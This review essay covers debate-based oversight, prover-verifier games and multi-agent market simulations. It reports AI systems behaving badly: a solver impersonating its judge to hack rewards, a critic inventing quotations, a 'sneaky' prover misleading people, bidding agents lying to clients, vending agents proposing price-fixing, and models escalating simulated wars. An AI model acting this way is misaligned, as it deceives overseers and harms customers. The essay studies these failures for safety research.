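Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote an objection, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge, voting eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

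Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer who doesn't have the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

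Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first and levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycling. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic, which suggests that the solver needed an opponent that adapted.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every contest, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words made the contests more even, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned its reward by convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, and by late in training it rarely conceded that one was correct.

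When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, although the replies also used capital letters and accusations. The same contest had made the solver better at mathematics and the critic more deceptive. Because the two roles share one set of weights, the deception might also appear in other tasks, but the researchers did not test this.

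The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result on whether the critic has to improve. In 2026 it simulated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that scored best with a weaker judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone led to reward hacking. Adding a critic reduced it, but choosing the strongest critiques gave no measurable further gain. The main test had only 28 questions, and picking the best of several samples puts less pressure on a judge than thousands of training steps. An adaptive critic may become necessary only once the solver has learned to exploit a fixed one.

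### When a critic helps the judge

Most experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task tested, including mathematics, coding and logic, when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Consultancy is fairly easy to beat under that condition, because a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time will often mislead the judge. Debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

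Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied the favourable case in which debaters can read a passage that the judge cannot see. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the same when they trained debaters on a reading task. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive did not make judges more accurate, so the benefit depended on having an opponent.

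Hiding passages from the judge may make debate look more helpful than it is, though, because a debater can help just by quoting the relevant lines. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let the judge see everything. A stronger model proposed answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and a critic could agree or disagree with each answer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

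Debate improved this score over consultancy in three of five model pairings. The gains were 14.0 points each for Qwen3.5 and Gemini models and 15.7 for Claude Opus models. In the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition was met in the two pairings that showed no gains. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

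### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then either read an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the wider topic. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

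| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Debate, with the final question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People | One model arguing for an answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Only the changes in the first and fourth rows were statistically significant. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. This result is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that people can reliably supervise experts by watching them argue. The mixed results for AI judges matter because developers cannot afford to have people judge every training example.

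### Flaws that neither side can find

Debates about a scientific fact or a short proof are easy cases, because a capable critic can usually find the error. In theory, debate can also settle much harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

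Suppose, for example, one model states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge can check whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes in the range. The model gives a separate count for each half of the range, and its rival names a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this with the half the rival named, and after 20 halvings one number remains, which the judge checks.

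The rival can win only if it can locate the error in its opponent's argument. Beth Barnes described this weakness in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest model claims that it is prime. Both models can run a quick test that shows it is not. The dishonest model then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is wrong, but finding it means factoring the number, which no known algorithm can do efficiently on an ordinary computer. The honest model loses, even though it is right, because it can't identify the false claim.

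*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part for further debate and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover gets a reward only if it is right about the direction, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

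Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, only one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, a challenger picks the false part only one time in four. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being true and the whole claim almost no chance. If the prover picks a part and says 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 when the part is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Saying the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

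Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can withstand any dishonest prover with comparable computing power, as long as each claim has few parts. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for a claim with q parts, which is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one that small doubts about its parts cannot overturn. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of 100 parts to be true has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each part may be enough to overturn the claim. The method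 rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments, which errs on the side of safety but could leave some correct answers unrewarded. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

As with GANs, a proof that a good solution exists does not mean that training will reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading questions. The prover barely changed, its subclaims often drifted from the original claim, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model. Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the theory. Their models failed to learn even without deliberate obfuscation, so the experiment did not test the problem the new rules are meant to solve.

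### Training a model to mislead on purpose

A debate judge usually stays fixed while the debaters learn its weaknesses. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge as well. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. Two provers learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept, a "helpful" one whose solutions were correct and a "sneaky" one whose solutions were incorrect. The verifier learned from the sneaky prover's convincing mistakes, much as a defender trains on an attacking model's attacks.

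Over training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who checked solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the provers had trained only against the small verifier. The contest made explanations clearer, but it also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. That is escalation of a harmful skill, though here the researchers trained the model to deceive. A developer who uses this method has to keep the sneaky model contained, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

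Training the verifier also requires knowing which solutions are correct. The method is therefore useful for teaching models to explain themselves clearly on problems with known answers, but it cannot directly replace debate on questions nobody can yet answer.

### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin proposes a similar check for society as a whole. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he argues that people could deal with most foreseeable problems from AI through reciprocal accountability, which is how they best deal with human oppression and error. This would require many different kinds of AI competing fairly in a generally open environment.

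In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else", Brin added that AI systems should be separate entities with lasting, verifiable identities. Each could then build a reputation, and people could reward those that exposed wrongdoing by others. He argues that people may be too slow to catch a very capable system, but that another system of similar ability may not be. He bases this on historical precedent. In court, a person facing a skilled lawyer hires another lawyer. In markets, companies have a reason to reveal their rivals' faults, and in science, researchers earn recognition by finding errors in each other's work.

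The debate experiments give this idea some support, because a critic stopped a solver from cheating a weaker judge. They also show why identity and reputation matter, because the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 was rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not its accusation was true. A rival with a lasting reputation would have more to lose from a false accusation, provided that someone eventually found out the truth. Courts can find out from evidence, markets from failed products and science from repeated experiments. For questions that people cannot check even later, reputation would depend on the same fallible judgments as a single debate.

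### Collusion

Rivals could also agree to hide each other's errors. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum game partly to prevent this. If a judge rewarded both models for appearing honest, they could settle on the same convincing lie. In a zero-sum game, they have nothing to gain from such a deal. But Irving and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong model might remove this protection by tampering with the scoring so that both sides always win. Brin's entities would have less protection against collusion even without such tampering, because they would have many dealings with each other and could trade silence for other favours.

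The researcher Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can avoid collusion even among very capable systems. Developers can choose systems with different designs, knowledge and tasks to check each other, and restrict what these systems remember and how they communicate. To collude, each system has to identify willing partners and trust them to keep quiet, and a single system can ruin the plan by reporting it. Adding more systems and making them less alike makes collusion harder.

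Drexler's argument is strongest when the systems differ and someone controls their communication. It is weaker for two copies of one model, which is what most debate training uses. Copies may share the same blind spots even if they never collude, as copies of KataGo apparently did in self-play with rings of stones. Systems are also harder to separate in open markets than in a laboratory, and language-model agents have colluded in market simulations.

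### Persuasion instead of truth

Style may sway the judge of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or heavy emphasis on an early point. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong.

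No single trick had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction, so the average effect of rhetoric may be smaller than they measured. But training would select tricks in a similar way, since it rewards whatever works on the judge. The tricks in this study came from written instructions, and a model trained for many steps might find more effective ones.

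The usual reply is that an opponent can expose a trick and designers can improve the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, and Carro and colleagues tested this. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in their study. Voting and discussion did not significantly help groups of AI judges. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Word limits, replies and varied human juries can reduce the reward for persuasion, but none of these experiments removed it.

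### Harm to people

Irving and colleagues consider the possibility that a strong model could manipulate a human judge into doing something dangerous through text alone. They recommend keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take many turns and the other model could win by pointing it out. This defence works only if the other model notices in time, and a single successful manipulation might cause lasting harm. For routine training, a developer can reduce people's exposure by using an AI judge, but then the weaknesses of AI judges matter more.

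Brin's proposal has a wider problem, because its contests would take place in the real world. A debater can only make statements, whereas an AI acting for a company might win by sabotaging a rival or harming people outside the dispute. Courts, markets and science limit this with rules, such as those against threatening witnesses or burning down a competitor's factory. These rules depend on institutions that can punish the competitors, so rivalry between AI systems could support such institutions but not replace them.

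Competition also needs openness to work as a check. Brin calls high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell shares automatically at great speed, "predatory" and notes that firms design them in secret. These programs compete intensely, but outsiders cannot see enough of what they do to hold them to account.

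## Language-model agents competing for customers, votes and contracts

David Brin expects rival AI systems to expose each other's wrongdoing, but competition might also reward the wrongdoers. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents help them most against their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by moral rules. Since 2025, several research teams have tested parts of this argument in simulations where language models compete for sales, votes, contracts or survival.

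### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The first premise rests on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- Individuals vary. AI agents can differ in their goals, knowledge and planning ability.
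- Each generation resembles the one before. Developers build new models from earlier designs and data.
- Some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt some agents and abandon others.

None of this requires DNA. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

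Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of its successors, Δz is the difference in the trait between the individual and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes that arise in copying. Suppose z measures how readily an agent misleads customers. If companies make more copies of the misleading agents, the first term is positive and raises the average. The equation applies equally to honesty, so the argument needs its second premise to show which traits will spread.

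Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends, as when a cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest. One reason to expect selfish AI is that an agent with fewer constraints has more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and also profit from an occasional undetected offence. A careful developer can't fix this alone, because less careful competitors may still win the market. Hendrycks adds that an agent can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful.

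### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. The result of selection depends on who selects and what they want. At present, people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich call AI "domesticated". They don't mean that it is safe, since breeders also produced fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

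Boudry and Friederich think this holds in competitive markets too. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about crashes and regulators set standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has far more uses, and so more ways to fail, and because engineers understand much less about how it works.

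They also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves and compete without human control, which they call "going feral". Biologists and AI researchers disagreed in 2026 about how close this is. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of AI that evolves by itself. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry places the evolutionary methods that AI developers now use in the breeder category. Müller and colleagues' most worrying point is that an imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour the ones best at escaping, which TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* summarises with a comparison to antibiotics.

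Domestication can also fail in a less exotic way, when people can't observe the trait they want to select for. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a customer often can't tell whether an advertisement is true. A customer who chooses the more appealing of two advertisements may therefore favour a false one, despite wanting the truth and even though people control every step. Most of the experiments so far test this situation.

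### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They used real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles as source material, with 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing in each task. Training worked as follows:

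1. The model wrote two messages about the same item, with some private reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, read both messages, commented on them and chose one.
3. The program trained the model to imitate the majority's choice, including the reasoning behind it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

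The simulated people saw the messages but not the source material, so they couldn't directly check for invented claims. El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version and had GPT-4o compare the messages with the source material. The table shows the results for the version that also learned from comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before → after |
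| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more often encouraged unsafe behaviour on social media.

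The paper's best-known figures make the effect sound larger. El and Zou report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is about three extra deceptive pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated gradings of the untrained model's pitches.

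It is also unclear whether success required deception. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misleading sales pitches increased again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

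The gains in appeal carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. Participants judged which description made them more likely to buy, so the result shows that the training made the model more persuasive. It does not show that people would keep rewarding false claims after finding them out.

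El and Zou attribute the damage to competition, but their design can't separate the effects of competition from those of training for approval. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and no rival adapted to what that model had learned. A useful control would train the model on ratings of single messages. If false claims increased as much, training for approval from an audience that can't check facts would be enough to explain the increase. There is some reason to expect this, since a model can become sycophantic, producing what people want to hear at the expense of accuracy, without a rival seller. In 2024 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to training for human approval.

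Competition could still matter earlier, by giving companies a reason to train models this way. Whether they can depends partly on the models' developers. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. This fits Boudry and Friederich's view that developers can choose what to select against, but it also shows that safeguards can cover some uses and not others.

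### One rewrite in the Bidding Arena

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that deception emerges spontaneously among competing agents as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the paper's Bidding Arena, two language models bid for a contract. Each has a private profile of its real skills, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say, and another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the profiles.

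The researchers designed the profiles to tempt the bidders to lie. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so an honest bidder has to admit to missing a requirement.

In the "evolution" step, one of the two agents reviews a session of bidding and rewrites its own instructions once. The researchers then test that agent again. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

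| Model | Contests won | Sessions with at least one falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

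Every model was already deceiving the client in at least 84% of sessions before it rewrote anything. Deception became denser during the process but didn't originate there. At least some of it was deliberate, since Gemini's reflections contained an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%. The rise in wins is harder to interpret because the client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders, yet no bidder on either side won more than 12% of contests in the baseline test.

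A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative can't spread once nearly everyone has adopted it. If E(S, T) is the payoff to strategy S against strategy T, then S is stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). In a contest with two bidders and one winner, two equally matched deceivers each win half the time. Honest bidding therefore can't spread among deceivers if a lone honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against them. Testing this requires a population of deceivers and an honest newcomer. Ying and colleagues included neither in their study, in which only one bidder changed its instructions, once.

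They did try steering the rewrite towards honesty, with instructions not to lie because being caught would ruin the agent's reputation. Gemini then won every contest in a set of ten scenarios, which seems to contradict the paper's title. But the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of the honesty-guided agents' turns, and Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided rewrite. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would fare.

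Ying and colleagues' best evidence that deception gives bidders an advantage is that strategies encouraging it transferred better. When they moved strategies from one scenario to nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won every contest with the strategies that encouraged deception, while Qwen won about two-thirds with its honesty-guided strategy. However, the client never discovered a lie, and no bidder had a reputation to lose. The warning in the honesty instructions was therefore false within the simulation, and a bidder that believed it gave up an advantage and gained nothing in return.

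Letting the two bidders question each other over several turns did little to prevent falsehoods either. Each model still told at least one in 80% or more of sessions. This result is less favourable than those of the debate experiments, but a bidder couldn't see its opponent's private profile and could only point out inconsistencies, whereas a critic in a mathematics debate can see the whole solution.

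### A year of selling snacks

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied models that nobody had trained or rewritten for the contest. It used Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from Andon Labs in which usually four models each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, sets its own prices and tries to make as much profit as it can. The models can email one another and transfer money or stock. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, and don't mention honesty or collusion.

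The data cover 20 simulated years, 13 models and 2,583 emails. A language model classified the emails, and a program compared factual claims with the simulator's records. Li and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices. About 325 emails (12.6%) met this definition. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 years, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. Two other language models classified similar shares as misaligned, 11.5% and 10.4%. All three models may have missed some cases, since the first found only 57% of the misaligned emails that one of the researchers had identified in a small sample.

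About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues examined the models' recorded reasoning where they could, and confirmed a misaligned intention in 33 of 218 flagged emails, mostly ones about collusion, but in none of the 131 that contained false claims. Of the false claims about past events, 137 concerned payments, which the sender could have checked in its own bank records. In 73% of these cases, the sender made the false claim within a simulated day of checking those records.

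Some of the deception was deliberate, though. For 69 emails that had seemed harmless, the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. The true number may be higher because the records only summarize the models' reasoning. The 12.6% is best read as the share of emails that would cause trouble in a real business, whatever the reason.

A model was more likely to send a misaligned email if its stock was low or if the recipient had recently sent it a misaligned email. A misaligned email among the last five from that recipient multiplied the odds by 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.18), which would raise the chance from the average of 12.6% to about 19%. Part of this increase could be because some pairs of models behave worse than others, but the odds were still 1.42 times as high when Li and colleagues compared each model only with itself. Low stock multiplied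 the odds by 1.58, but that effect was smaller and not statistically significant with either of the other judges.

The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, which compounds to a fall of nearly three-quarters over a year. If models answer bad behaviour with bad behaviour, one would expect the odds to rise instead. Bankruptcies may have removed some of the worst offenders, but the decline also occurred within individual businesses. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may test one another early on and then settle into a routine.

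The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% for the best-behaved model to 38.1% for the worst, but it did not correlate with capability, measured by how much money each model made when it ran a business alone (ρ = −0.07). More capable models also didn't single out weaker models. The comparison covered only 12 models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that stronger models will deceive more whenever they compete.

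Li and colleagues compared profits with and without rivals, and found that average profit fell from $3,076 to $1,447 when models had to share customers. But this study also lacks a control without competition for honesty, so models that are not competing might make just as many false claims about payments.

Studies of simulated international crises have a similar limitation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to keep such models away from military decisions. But the simulation didn't train the models or make them more capable, so the escalation reflected tendencies they already had.

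### Selection without a stated goal

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, came closer to testing Hendrycks's argument by letting selection act on a population. They gave 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

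Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about the payment rules.

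The two markets put nearly equal pressure on the first agents. In the market with fines, an agent earns 100 units for every answer and loses 500 for each wrong one, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. The first agents were right only 37% of the time and lost an average of about 215 units a round. In the market with token charges, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens a round. The first agents used about 309 and lost an average of 209 units.

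| Market | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market with token charges, accuracy collapsed although nothing rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less were cheaper to run, but Claude makes more arithmetic mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. One surviving prompt in that market began "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market asked for step-by-step work and double-checking.

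Random replacement, shown in the last row, removes the advantage of successful agents and so isolates the effect of copying, which is the second term of the Price equation. Rewriting alone seems to have made prompts more careful, although the rise from 38% to 67% was not statistically significant with ten runs per market. Selection for cheapness outweighed any such tendency. Neither of the earlier market experiments had such a control.

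The study partly supports both sides of the dispute. As Hendrycks predicted, selection produced agents that took payment for nearly worthless work, without any agent having to intend it. In support of Boudry and Friederich, a fine for errors produced the opposite result from the same starting point. The result depended on whether the market checked the answers. Customers do check many products, but almost every company that runs a language model pays for tokens, so it has a reason to cut costs even where nobody verifies the work.

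Pilgrim and colleagues tested a single model on a single task. The agents competed only to have their prompts copied, and one agent's answers never affected another's balance. Wrong sums are not lies, so the experiment shows that selection can degrade an unrewarded trait but not that it produces deception.

### When rivals stop competing

Competitors may also agree not to compete, which produces neither robustness nor escalation. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day if both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns $18 that day, but the agreement then collapses and both earn $5 a day afterwards. Let δ be the value a seller puts on a dollar earned tomorrow relative to a dollar earned today. Keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 18 + 5δ/(1 − δ), so the seller does better by keeping it if δ is more than 8/13, or about 0.62. Sellers that care enough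 about future profit can keep prices high without a contract, as long as each expects the other to retaliate if undercut.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple programs set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, without any instruction to collude. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sara Fish and colleagues that found tacit collusion among language models that could see one another's prices. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which two agents coordinated their prices using strategic guidance written by another language model.

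Collusion may be less stable outside such experiments. Li and colleagues summarise *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, as finding that collusion weakens when agents differ as they typically do in real use. The example above suggests one reason. If one seller has a δ of 0.9 and the other has a δ of 0.5, the second gains by undercutting, and the agreement fails. The finding fits Eric Drexler's advice to use dissimilar systems as checks on one another.

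The vending-machine agents tried to collude. About 21% of the misaligned emails, or nearly 70, were about coordinating prices. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and mentioned that it had been discussing prices with two other operators. Li and colleagues counted such proposals whether or not anyone accepted them, so the total doesn't show that customers paid more. It is also unclear whether models from the same company treat each other differently. Based on the main judge's ratings, same-company pairs were about as likely as other pairs to exchange misaligned emails of any kind, but based on the ratings of one of the other judges, their odds were 1.71 times as high.

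Sellers that collude have little reason to offer a better product or catch each other cheating. Collusion can also be hard to detect. The vending-machine agents made their proposals in plain English, which an auditor could search for, but Calvano and colleagues' programs exchanged no messages, so the only evidence was in the prices.

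## Contests between deployed systems in security and trading

In real computer networks and stock markets, unlike in the simulated markets, the people who lose a contest lose real data or money. Many parties are involved, including some who never agreed to take part, and no referee limits what an attacker may try. Evidence from these contests can therefore show whether skills that look impressive in a test make a difference outside it.

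Evidence from deployed systems lacks a control group. Zaman and colleagues could compare digital hosts with and without parasites, but researchers can't compare the internet with a version that has no attackers. If attacks become more frequent, the cause could be an arms race, better AI models that developers trained for other purposes, or more people attempting attacks. The record is also incomplete because some victims don't report attacks and others never notice them.

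### Finding and fixing flaws

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs. The organisers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what there was to find.

In the final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA reports these results as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages fit a total of 63 flaws. DARPA's closing slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, count 70 flaws, which lowers the final's figures to 77% and 61%, still well above the semifinal's.

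A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They supplied 11 patches for these, all in Java.

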